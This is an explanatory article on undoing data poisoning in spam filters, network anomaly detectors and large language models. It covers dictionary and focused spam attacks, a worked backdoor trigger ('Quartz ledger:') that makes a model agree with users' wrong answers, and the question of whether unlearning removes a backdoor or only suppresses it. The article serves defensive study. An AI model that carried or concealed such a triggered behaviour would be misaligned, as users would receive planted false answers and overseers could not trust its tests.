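# Undoing poisoned updates in spam filters and large language models

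## What a poisoned update is and how one can be undone

Training a machine learning system turns examples into parameters, the stored numbers that determine how the system responds to a new input. Anyone who can slip examples into the training data can therefore change the parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this data poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A *poisoned update* is a change in a trained model that comes from planted or corrupted training data or feedback. Deleting the bad examples afterwards doesn't change the parameters, so someone has to retrain the model, replace it or edit it. How hard that is depends heavily on the kind of system, and spam filters and large language models are near opposite ends of the range.

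### A filter and a language model

A spam or abuse filter labels messages, for example as "spam" or "legitimate". Spammers keep changing their wording, so the operator retrains the filter every so often on recent mail. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a poisoned update that exploits this routine. A spammer plans a campaign with the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before launching it, the spammer sends innocent-looking mail with the same words in another order: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that ignores word order cannot tell the two apart. If it retrains on the innocent-looking mail before the campaign starts, it learns to associate those words with legitimate messages, and the campaign gets through. The spammer doesn't need access to the operator's computers, but does need some luck with the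 timing of the retraining.

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developer trains it in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text across a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate example answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update to the models behind ChatGPT starts from a pretrained model and involves new rounds of the later stages.

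Poison can enter at any of these stages. NIST gives the example of a public dataset that is a list of web addresses. An attacker buys some of the domains on the list and replaces their content. Attackers can also poison example answers and human ratings, since developers may collect them from many people. Each stage builds on the parameters that the previous one produced, so poison from pretraining is already in the model when fine-tuning begins. An operator can rebuild a small filter from scratch whenever it misbehaves, but repeating the pretraining of a leading language model costs far too much to be a routine repair.

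Developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model's parameters at particular points in training. A developer might store a checkpoint at the end of pretraining, then go back to it months later and fine-tune it again with better example answers.

### Poison that shows and poison that hides

Some poison makes a system worse at everything. Barreno and colleagues describe a "rogue filter", which an attacker produces by sending spam stuffed with ordinary words. The filter learns that these words indicate spam and begins to block normal mail. The researchers carried out a version of this attack on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. Users notice when their mail stops arriving, and the operator's routine measurements should also reveal the problem, because according to NIST this kind of poisoning usually shows in standard metrics such as accuracy. The operator then knows there is something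 to repair. Barreno and colleagues point out that users who detect a failure may abandon the system, but an undetected failure can be even more dangerous.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. In an example from Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a developer fine-tunes a small language model to answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer ("I think the answer is Quito"), and the training examples teach the model to answer correctly regardless. An attacker plants a backdoor by altering a fraction of the examples, putting the trigger "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changing the answer to agree with the user's suggestion. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the finished model answers Lima, but if "Quartz ledger:"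 comes before the same question, it answers Quito.

Triggers can take many forms besides odd phrases. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, report that researchers have used long text templates, topics and cues that work across languages. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a class of conditions rather than a single string. The attacker also needs the trigger to be rare in normal use. NIST notes that if it appeared often, users would see the odd behaviour and become suspicious.

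The usual measure of a backdoor is its *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If a tester puts "Quartz ledger:" before 200 questions that each suggest a wrong answer, and the model agrees with 190 of the suggestions, the attack success rate is 95%. Researchers also report the model's performance on clean inputs, because an attack that ruined its ordinary answers would be easy to notice. For classifiers, they measure clean performance by accuracy. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists alternatives for models that write free text, including perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a passage.

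The attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as the planted behaviour. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture*, a forum post from 2026, discusses a backdoor that makes a model refuse every request with one fixed sentence. If the test searches for that exact sentence, a model that starts its refusal with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" counts as cured, although it still refuses to help. A falling attack success rate is therefore weaker evidence of repair than it looks, unless the tester also checks that the model gives useful answers to triggered inputs.

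Some cases fall between the rogue filter and the backdoor. The watch campaign stays hidden until the spammer launches it, but the poison works only for one message and its close variants, whereas a backdoor phrase would get any message past the filter. NIST would class this as targeted poisoning. Li and colleagues also distinguish safety alignment drift, a shift in a model's behaviour across many inputs with no trigger, such as a growing tendency to answer harmful requests. Any user can run into drift, but a developer can miss it if their tests measure something else.

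### Four ways to undo a poisoned update

The easiest repair is to let the poison age out. This takes an expiry rule, usually a *sliding window*, which drops the oldest training data as new data arrives. Suppose that a filter retrains every night on the last 30 days of mail and that an attacker sends poison on days 1 to 5. On day 35 the window covers days 6 to 35, so the training data holds no poison, even if nobody ever detected the attack. Without an expiry rule, the poison is only diluted. A thousand bad messages are 10% of a collection of 10,000 and 1% of a collection of 100,000, but the share never reaches zero. The operator also has to retrain the filter from scratch each night, because if training starts from the previous night's parameters, old messages can still influence the filter after they have left the window. Ageing out only helps once the attack has stopped, since until then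 new mail keeps bringing in more poison.

Language models have no equivalent of the window, because their developers don't rebuild them from last month's text. Developers can instead try *clean training*, which is further training on data that contains no poison. This is attractive because they already do so much further training, but it works only if the training changes the parameters that produce the backdoor. Training compares the model's output on an example with the output the developer wants, then adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. The Quartz ledger model already answers ordinary questions correctly, so training on them leaves little difference to shrink and does little to change whatever parameters produce the backdoor.

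A developer who knows the trigger can get around this by training on triggered questions with correct answers. Some defences try to reconstruct an unknown trigger from the model so that the developer can do the same. Without the trigger, the developer can only train on ordinary inputs and hope the effect carries over to triggered ones. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a 2026 forum report on backdoors that can survive safety training, suggests that a model trained to talk like a pirate everywhere may also do so on triggered inputs, instead of giving the planted response. It is hard to know in advance whether the effect of a given kind of training will extend to triggered inputs.

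*Rollback* means returning a deployed system to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The developer does not have to understand what went wrong inside the model, but does need a clean saved version, and identifying one requires knowing roughly when the poison arrived. This is easy if users start complaining the day after an update. With a backdoor, there may be no complaints for months, and by then the developer may have built several more versions on top of the poisoned one. If the poison came in during pretraining, every checkpoint from that point on may carry it, including the base model that the developer assumes is clean. Rolling back also discards any improvements from the later training.

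The most exact repair is to find the bad data and produce a model without it. Developers can search for that data using *data attribution*, which means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. NIST describes a related technique, poison forensics, in which investigators trace an attack caught in a running system back to the training examples responsible. The developer can then retrain without those examples or use *machine unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training data.

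NIST divides unlearning methods into exact and approximate ones. Exact unlearning is retraining, either from scratch or from a checkpoint (which for this purpose has to predate the bad data). Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters and is cheaper, with weaker guarantees. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, state the target formally. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of outputs from an ideal model, one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Unlearning looks for a model whose output distribution $p_u$ is as close to the ideal as possible:

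$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $D$ is a measure of the distance between two distributions, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that the chosen method can reach. To compute $p^*$, the developer would have to do the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid, so nobody can measure the distance directly on a large model.

The definition also assumes that the list of examples to forget is given. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluations of unlearning assume this too, but that real requests often come without such a list. In their copyright example, someone wants a model to stop reproducing a song, but nobody knows which of the many copies and quotations in the training text are responsible. Finding the examples is probably harder for a developer with a poisoned model, because the attacker has a reason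 to make them look ordinary. Li and colleagues write that a defender normally knows neither the form of the trigger nor which samples are poisoned.

### Suppression and removal

A treatment that stops a bad behaviour may have *removed* it or only *suppressed* it, leaving it hidden and able to return under further training. Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by which of these they aim for, and argue that many methods designed for removal only suppress in practice. One explanation, which Li and colleagues cite from earlier research, is that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability but leaves the ability itself intact, so the old behaviour returns if the wrapper is removed.

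Suppose there are three copies of the Quartz ledger model. The untreated copy has a working backdoor, the suppressed copy has a hidden one, and the clean copy has none. All three answer Lima when asked for the capital of Peru without the trigger, so an ordinary test cannot identify even the untreated copy. With the trigger, the untreated copy agrees that it is Quito, while the other two still answer Lima. To tell the suppressed copy from the clean one, a tester has to disturb both, for instance by training them further, and then try the trigger again.

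All of this assumes that the tester knows the trigger. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long (tokens are the units into which a model divides text). The model Khilar uses for most of the experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are nearly six billion billion possible four-token phrases, far too many to try one by one.

A good score can mislead even a tester who has the trigger. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that a very low attack success rate after a clean-up does not show that the backdoor is gone, and proposes re-tuning the cleaned model as a check. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) likewise warns that traces left in a supposedly purified model can let an attacker reactivate the backdoor with specially altered inputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*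 (2026) describes an intermediate level between suppression and true forgetting, at which the knowledge is weaker but still there.

These checks can mislead, because a strong enough probe can put a behaviour into a model instead of finding it there. Ren and colleagues mention attacks that tune the numerical form of an input so aggressively that they extract "forgotten" facts from models that never saw them. Re-tuning on triggered examples raises the same doubt, since a model that quickly shows the backdoor again might be learning it afresh. The sensible control is to put a model that was never poisoned through the same procedure and see whether the treated model picks up the behaviour faster. If it doesn't, that is decent evidence of removal but not proof, and Ren and colleagues know of no conclusive way to verify removal in a language model.

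Suppression may be good enough for an operator who will never train the model again and controls its inputs, but it is a poor choice for a model that other people will fine-tune. When an operator rebuilds a filter from scratch, there is little doubt about whether the poison was removed or only suppressed, because the operator can check the training data. If the poisoned messages are not in the new training set, nothing in the new filter came from them.

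## SpamBayes: poison held in word counts

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The "rogue filter" in the previous section comes from this work. SpamBayes learns by storing counts of how many spam and legitimate messages it has trained on, and how many of each contained a given word. Poison in such a filter consists of counts that are too high, so we can work out by hand how each repair changes them.

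Several other filters, including BogoFilter and the learning part of SpamAssassin, use the same rule. SpamAssassin combines it with other components, so the same attacks might have only a small overall effect there, as Barreno points out in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008).

### How the filter scores a message

SpamBayes splits an email into tokens, which here are words, pieces of web addresses, header elements and other strings of characters. It notes whether a token appears in the message and ignores order and repetition. Let $N_S$ and $N_H$ be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data (the H stands for "ham", the usual slang for legitimate mail), and let $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ be the numbers of each that contain the word $w$. The raw score of the word is

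$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

This compares how common the word is in spam with how common it is in legitimate mail. If 2% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail contain the word, it scores 2/3. A word that has appeared only in spam scores 1 and a word that has appeared only in legitimate mail scores 0, even if the filter has seen it just once. That would be overconfident, so SpamBayes mixes the raw score with a starting guess:

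$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s + N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s + N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, $x$ is the starting guess and $s$ is its weight. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, gives the defaults as $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$. A word that has appeared only in spam therefore scores 0.75 after one message and 0.995 after a hundred.

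To judge a new email, SpamBayes takes at most 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for pooling independent tests:

$$S = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w} \ln f(w)\Big), \qquad I = \frac{1 + S - H}{2}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of tokens used, $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, and $H$ is the same as $S$ but with $1 - f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. $S$ is close to 1 when the words point towards spam, and $H$ is close to 1 when they point towards legitimate mail. By default, SpamBayes labels the email legitimate if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if $I$ is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

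### Attacks through correctly labelled spam

The rogue filter comes from a dictionary attack, in which each email contains an enormous list of ordinary words. The recipients mark these emails as spam, and the operator includes them the next time the filter retrains (weekly, in the researchers' scenario). This raises the spam count of every word on the list. Careful labelling doesn't prevent the attack, because the emails really are spam. Barreno doubts that anyone but the most sophisticated users could tell whether a particular spam message would damage the filter.

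The attacker has little reason to leave any word out of an attack email. Adding one word doesn't change the score of another word in that email, and raising a word's score generally raises the score of any message that contains it. The scores of rare words change the most. If 101 attack emails are added to a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, the raw score of a common word that was in 500 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages rises from 0.17 to 0.28, which still points towards legitimate mail. The score of a word that was in only 5 legitimate messages and no spam rises from 0 to about 0.95. Nelson notes that rare words are easy to corrupt, but any one of them is unlikely to appear in the next email. A long list gets around this by corrupting many rare words at once.

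Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection built around Enron emails. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not choose its headers. Attack emails containing the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet newsgroup postings made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when they made up about 1% of the training set (101 emails). The researchers counted legitimate mail labeled "unsure" as misclassified, on the grounds that a user who has to search through unsure messages for real mail gets little benefit from the filter.

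Nelson later repeated the experiment with more word lists. The 90,000-word Usenet list now made the filter misclassify 37% of legitimate mail. A 25,000-word Usenet list made it misclassify 19%, and the 98,568-word Aspell English dictionary 18%. The shorter Usenet list was as effective as the much longer dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings, which people use in real email. A simulated attack containing every possible token made the filter misclassify 96% of legitimate mail.

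The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack. With 204 attack emails, the Aspell version contains seven times as many tokens as the whole original training set. A filter could refuse to train on very long messages, and a limit of 5,000 tokens would have excluded fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection. Real mail may be longer, though, because the collection's editors had removed many attachments. An attacker could also divide the dictionary among more emails, but would have to send about 2,000 to put each Aspell word into 101 emails under that limit.

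A focused attack needs far fewer words because it aims at one future email. For example, a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid could send the customer spam that names the rival, its products and its employees. After the filter trains on this spam, the real bid may land in the spam folder. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 randomly chosen target emails with an inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker sent 300 emails and had a 30% chance of guessing each token in the target, the filter's label changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and a 50% chance per token, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

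These numbers turned out to be low. In the later version of the experiment, Nelson used only targets with more than 100 tokens and gave the attacker a fixed share of each target's tokens, instead of an independent chance of getting each one. When the attacker knew half of the target's tokens, 101 attack emails in an inbox of 10,000 got the target misclassified over 90% of the time.

An attacker can also poison the counts for legitimate mail. In what Nelson calls a pseudospam attack, the attacker sends emails with harmless text but the same kind of headers as the spam they plan to send later. If users let the filter train on these emails as legitimate mail, it learns to treat those headers as signs of legitimate mail. When such emails made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes let through or marked as unsure more than 80% of the attacker's later spam, compared with about 10% before the attack.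 This attack is less plausible than the dictionary attack because it requires users to mislabel the messages.

It is unclear how often spammers have used these attacks. Mason (2008) said in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, that a report had described a very similar attack in 2004 and that he had not seen spammers use it since. Nelson reproduces several emails from 2006 to 2010 that consist of long strings of unusual words and advertise nothing. He suspects that they were attacks on his colleagues' filters, but adds that nobody had observed them on the scale needed to poison a large commercial filter.

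### Dilution, expiry and subtraction

Suppose the attack succeeds and then stops, leaving the rare word from the example above with a raw score of 0.95. The operator can keep all the mail, use a sliding window or subtract the attack emails. Assume 1,000 clean messages arrive each week, half of them spam, and the word still appears in one legitimate message in a thousand and in no genuine spam. The table shows how the word's counts change.

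| Situation | Spam messages | Legitimate messages | Spam with the word | Legitimate with the word | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| After 101 attack emails | 5,101 | 5,000 | 101 | 5 | 0.95 |
| One year later, all mail kept | 31,101 | 31,000 | 101 | 31 | 0.76 |
| One year later, ten-week window | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| One year later, attack emails subtracted | 31,000 | 31,000 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

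Dilution is weak because clean mail never reduces the count of 101. It only increases the other counts, which grow slowly for a rare word. After a year the operator has added 52,000 clean messages, more than five times the original training set, and the word still counts as fairly strong evidence of spam. SpamBayes ignores scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so the word stops doing harm when its score falls to 0.6, which takes about two and a half years. It takes more than five and a half years for the word to become evidence of legitimate mail again.

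With a ten-week window, the damage lasts ten weeks after the last attack email and then disappears completely. While an attack email is in the window, though, it counts for more than it would in a larger collection. Smoothing makes little difference. The word's smoothed score is 0.08 before the attack, 0.95 just after it, and 0.08 again once the attack emails have expired.

Subtraction gives the same result immediately. The operator subtracts 101 from the number of spam messages and from the spam count of each word that all the attack emails contained. Peters (2003), a SpamBayes developer, told a user who wanted to take back a misclassified message, "The math is exactly reversible". The classifier has separate methods for learning and unlearning a message. This works because SpamBayes arrives at the same model whatever order the messages come in. Subtracting a message therefore leaves exactly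 the filter the operator would have had if the message had never arrived, without retraining. In a neural network, each training example changes parameters that later examples change again, so there is no separate contribution to subtract.

Both repairs assume that the rest of the mail is labelled correctly. Many users train the filter on its own decisions and correct only the mistakes they notice. While the filter is poisoned, it sends legitimate mail to the spam folder, and any that nobody moves back goes into the next training set as spam. Those messages then raise the spam counts of the same words. Subtracting the original 101 emails would leave these mislabelled messages in the counts, and with a sliding window they could in principle cause more legitimate mail to be mislabelled after the attack emails had expired. An operator should therefore delete the attack emails and also check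 the spam folder for legitimate mail from the period of the attack.

### What SpamAssassin can forget

SpamAssassin is a working filter that supports these repairs. The manual for its training tool, *sa-learn*, lists a "forget" command that reverses the training on a given message. The operator has to supply the original message, because the database stores token counts and not the text of emails. SpamAssassin also has to have learned from that message before, which it checks in a separate record of the messages it has seen and the label it learned for each. If it learned a message under the wrong label, running the tool again with the right one corrects the mistake. Relabeling doesn't help with a dictionary attack, because the attack emails already have the right label. The operator has to use the forget command instead, which is impossible if they have already deleted the emails.

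SpamAssassin also has an expiry command, but it doesn't implement the example's sliding window. It removes individual tokens according to when they last appeared, to stop the database from filling the disk. By default, automatic expiry begins only when the database holds more than 150,000 tokens, and it tries to reduce the number to 112,500. An operator can force a run earlier, but SpamAssassin abandons it if there are fewer than 1,000 tokens to remove.

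A token's expiry clock restarts whenever the token appears in a newly learned email or contributes to a classification. According to SpamAssassin's wiki, forcing expiry every month therefore leaves more than a month of data, and "the most important tokens never get purged". This is nearly the opposite of what an operator needs after a dictionary attack. Most of the attacker's words never appear in the victim's mail, so they can expire, but they were harmless anyway. The rare word in the example appears in a legitimate message about once a fortnight, and each appearance can keep its poisoned count from expiring.

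Token expiry does work against a different attack. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, a 2006 review, Graham-Cumming flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained a single random eight-letter word. This raised the filter's spam total and so made every real spam word look rarer. It took about 340,000 of these messages to get 101 ordinary spam messages through. He notes that purging rarely seen words would defeat the attack, since the random words don't recur.

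SpamAssassin users can also replace the whole database, either by restoring a saved copy or by clearing it and training again on saved mail. The manual recommends training on at least 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and reports that using more than about 5,000 made no significant difference to accuracy in the developers' tests. If that holds generally, an operator who has kept a few months of sorted mail can replace the poisoned filter with one about as accurate as it was before the poisoning.

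### Retraining on attack mail

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested whether retraining helps when the new training data includes the attacker's own messages. In a good word attack, a spammer evades a filter by adding words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The naive Bayes filter, like SpamBayes, treats each word as separate evidence, while the maximum entropy filter sets the weights of all the words together to predict the labels as well as possible.

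In the strongest attacks, the spammer found good words by sending test messages to the filter and seeing which got through. Adding 29 of these words got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and adding 9 did the same for the maximum entropy filter, though finding the words took more than 60,000 test messages. In the retraining experiment, Lowd and Meek gave the spammer a list of 1,000 good words and added words from it at random to each spam message until the message got through or 100 words had been added. The amount of spam blocked fell by between 62.52% and 99.94%, depending on the filter and how the words were chosen.

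Lowd and Meek then took 5,000 recent messages, added good words to the spam but not to the legitimate mail, and put them all in the training data. They also duplicated these messages to give them more weight against the original 500,000. The retrained filters blocked almost exactly as much spam during the attack as the original filters had blocked before it, and only 0.15% less in the worst case. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective, and they assumed that an operator can retrain faster than a spammer can find new words.

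Graham-Cumming describes this as retraining that worked "even when the retraining data had been poisoned". That is true only in a limited sense, because all the stuffed spam was correctly labeled, and the filters had to learn that spam now contained these words in order to catch it. Such data would be expected to make legitimate messages with the same words look like spam, as a dictionary attack does. Lowd and Meek adjusted each filter to misclassify 10% of legitimate mail, so this harm would have reduced the amount of spam blocked, but they found no such drop. However, their spammer used a list of 1,000 words and put at most 100 in a message, whereas the dictionary attack puts tens of thousands in each one.

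Retraining on correctly labelled attack spam defeats a spammer who wants to sneak messages through, but it is also how a dictionary attack poisons the filter. To undo a dictionary attack by retraining, the operator has to leave the attack emails out of the training data.

### Finding the attack emails

An operator who doesn't know which emails to remove can try changing the filter's thresholds instead. Nelson and colleagues noticed that a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so different thresholds might still separate the two. They trained a filter on half of the poisoned data and used the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then stopped sending legitimate mail to the spam folder and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails were only 1% of the inbox. The new thresholds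 reduced the poison's effect but left the inflated counts in the filter.

Their other defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how much training on each message harms the filter. In the first version, the researchers drew a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from the existing mail. They trained one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the message under test, then counted how many more validation messages the second filter got wrong. They averaged this count over five different draws and excluded the message from training if the average increase in errors was large enough.

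With only 20 training messages, the test takes little computation and a dictionary email is easy to detect. Most words in the validation messages don't appear in so small a training set, so the filter gives them the starting score of 0.5 and ignores them. After training on one dictionary email as spam, the filter gives every such word on the email's list a score of 0.75 and counts it as evidence of spam. A word that was in one of ten legitimate training messages and no spam goes from 0.25 to 0.48, so the filter stops using it as evidence of legitimate mail. An ordinary spam message has the same effects, but only on the comparatively few words it contains.

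The researchers tried the test on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 copies each of seven variants of the dictionary attack. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those values caught all the attack emails and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

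Nelson ran a larger experiment with inboxes of about 1,000 messages, training sets of 100 and a cut-off based on how much harm normal messages do. The test again caught every dictionary email, but this time it also rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. When there was no attack, using the test lowered the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 97% to 95% and raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%. Nelson suggests that some normal messages confuse the filter more than they help it. He also warns that the test could slow learning, because the first examples of a new kind of spam may look harmful and get rejected.

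This test is brute-force data attribution. It measures a message's effect on the filter by retraining, so checking a thousand messages means training thousands of small filters. Nelson considers that a substantial amount of computation, but training a SpamBayes filter only means counting the words in some emails. The test gives the operator a list of messages to subtract, which should be nearly complete for a dictionary attack.

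The test misses most focused attack emails. It rejected 25% of them when the attacker knew every token in the target email, and 7% when the attacker knew a tenth of the tokens. When there was no defence, an attacker with full knowledge kept every target email out of the inbox, and adding the test let only 21% of them through. The test can detect harm only to messages in its validation sets, which come from mail that has already arrived, whereas a focused attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet. If few past emails mention the rival contractor or its products, the test will measure about as much damage from spam full of those names as from any other spam.

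An operator who has found the missing bid in the spam folder should have an easier time. They can add the bid to the validation set and run the test again, or search the saved spam for the words in the bid that have suspiciously high scores. Either way, the attack emails ought to stand out, and the operator can subtract them. But someone has to notice that the bid is missing, and a customer who wasn't expecting it has no reason to look.

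## Sliding windows in practice: a network anomaly detector and Gmail

The SpamBayes example showed that a sliding window removes poison on schedule but gives each attack email more weight until then. Both effects are easiest to calculate for a simpler system, the centroid anomaly detector. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how quickly an attacker can mislead one.

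The detector learns what normal traffic looks like. It represents each piece of traffic, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space, and averages $n$ of these points to get a centre. If a new point lies within a fixed distance $r$ of the centre, the detector accepts it and uses it to update the centre. Otherwise it raises an alarm and leaves the point out of training. Suppose an attacker wants to send an exploit, a request that makes a vulnerable program run harmful code, but the exploit lies more than $r$ from the centre. The attacker first sends other requests that the detector will accept and that move the centre towards the exploit. The detector accepts the exploit once the centre is within $r$ of it.

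### Moving the centre

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its training data, and can add points but not change existing ones. The best place for an attack point is on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit. The detector would reject a point farther out, and a point closer in would move the centre less.

Suppose that the detector keeps everything. The first attack point is one of $n+1$ points in the average, so it moves the centre by $r/(n+1)$. The next moves it by $r/(n+2)$, and so on. After $k$ attack points,

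$$\text{shift} = r\left(\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+k}\right) \le r\ln\left(1 + \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

Nelson and Joseph first analysed this case in 2006. The attack's total effect grows logarithmically with the number of attack points. This helps the operator, because each point has less effect than the one before it.

Now suppose the memory has a fixed size. In the simplest version, average replacement, the detector stores only the centre and moves it $1/n$ of the way towards each new point. An attack point on the edge is always $r$ away, so it moves the centre by $r/n$, and $k$ of them move it by $kr/n$. With $n = 1{,}000$, a shift of $5r$ takes 5,000 attack points. If the detector keeps every point, the same shift takes about $1{,}000 \times (e^5 - 1)$, or 147,000.

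A sliding window that drops the oldest point is even easier to attack. The first 1,000 points to leave the window are clean and lie around the original centre. As the attack moves the centre away from them, replacing one with an attack point shifts the centre by more than $r/n$. Under the same assumptions, the first 1,000 attack points shift the centre by about $1.7r$, and a shift of $5r$ takes about 2,700 attack points.

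Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing whichever stored point was most similar to the new one. They expected this to make poisoning harder because it keeps the stored points varied, but the shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points. When they tested this rule on real web traffic with 250 stored points and 20 exploits, the attacker needed to send only 2% to 35% as many points as the detector stored.

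### Moving it back

Suppose the attack stops after a shift of $5r$, and the operator then trains the detector on clean points, which on average lie at the original centre. Under average replacement, each clean point removes a thousandth of the remaining shift, so 693 clean points halve it, since $0.999^{693}$ is about one half. A detector that keeps every point holds about 148,000 points when the attack stops, and needs about 148,000 clean points to halve the shift.

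| Memory | Attack points for a shift of $5r$ | Clean points to halve it | Clean points to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 147,000 | 148,000 | Never complete |
| Fixed, average replacement | 5,000 | 693 | Never complete |
| Fixed, oldest point out | 2,700 | 550 | 1,000 |

In this example, average replacement reduces the effort needed for the attack by a factor of about 30 and the effort needed for recovery by a factor of more than 200. But it never fully removes the poison. After 1,000 clean points, 37% of the shift remains, whereas a window that always drops its oldest point no longer contains any attack points.

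A shift of $5r$ is much larger than the attacks in Kloft and Laskov's data required. Their 20 exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the accepted region. To shift the centre by $0.18r$ with 1,000 stored points, an attacker needs 180 attack points under average replacement and 197 if the detector keeps everything. The difference in recovery is larger, since halving the shift takes 693 clean points under average replacement and about 1,200 if the detector keeps everything. Unlimited memory gives real protection against shifts this small only once the detector has collected a lot of data. With 100,000 stored points, the attacker would need about 19,700 attack points. But the detector would also adapt slowly to legitimate changes in traffic, which Kloft and Laskov argue defeats the purpose of updating it.

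### Attacks mixed with normal traffic

The calculation so far assumes that every point during the attack comes from the attacker. Normally, clean points keep arriving and pull the centre back. Let $\nu$ be the attacker's share of the training data and $D$ the current shift. Under average replacement, an attack point adds $r/n$ to the shift, while a clean point removes $D/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $\nu r = (1-\nu)D$, which gives

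$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

The expected shift can't exceed this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by about $0.053r$, and an attacker with half the data can move it by $r$. A shift of $5r$ would take 83% of the data.

The formula predicts that the attacker needs 5.5% of the traffic for the closest exploit in the experiments and 15.2% for the farthest. In simulations, the attack for the farthest exploit succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. Kloft and Laskov point out that sending even 5% of the traffic could be very expensive on a busy site. It would presumably be cheap on a quiet site.

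### A detector that rejects its own correction

The recovery figures and the limit on the shift both depend on the detector accepting clean points. If all clean points lie within $r$ of the original centre, none of them lies within $r$ of a centre that has moved by more than $2r$. After a shift of $5r$, the detector would reject all 693 clean points that were expected to halve the shift, so the centre would not move. The detector would not drop its oldest points either, because it drops a point only when it accepts a new one. A window based on dates would discard the attack points as they aged, but the detector would still reject the clean points needed to replace them.

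Smaller shifts cause a milder version of the problem. The first clean points to fall outside the radius are those farthest from the exploit, which would have pulled the centre back most strongly. Kloft and Laskov note that the centre moves faster once clean points start to drop out. The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises, even if their share of the traffic stays the same.

Correcting the detector therefore requires labels from another source. Barreno and colleagues assume that a learning system has one, and mention sorting examples by hand or observing the examples' effects on a test system. With trustworthy labels, an operator can make the detector train on clean points that it would otherwise reject. The recovery figures in the table are for a detector corrected this way.

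Kloft and Laskov propose using false alarms as a warning. If the detector rejects more than a set share of clean points, the operator loads a state saved before the attack. In the 2010 version of their paper, they also have the operator switch off updates for a while so the attacker can't immediately start again. They set the radius so that the detector would normally reject 0.1% of clean traffic, and found 0.5% to be a reasonable limit. With that limit, an attacker who controls 5% of the data can shift the centre by at most about $0.058r$ on average, even though the detector may now reject some clean points.

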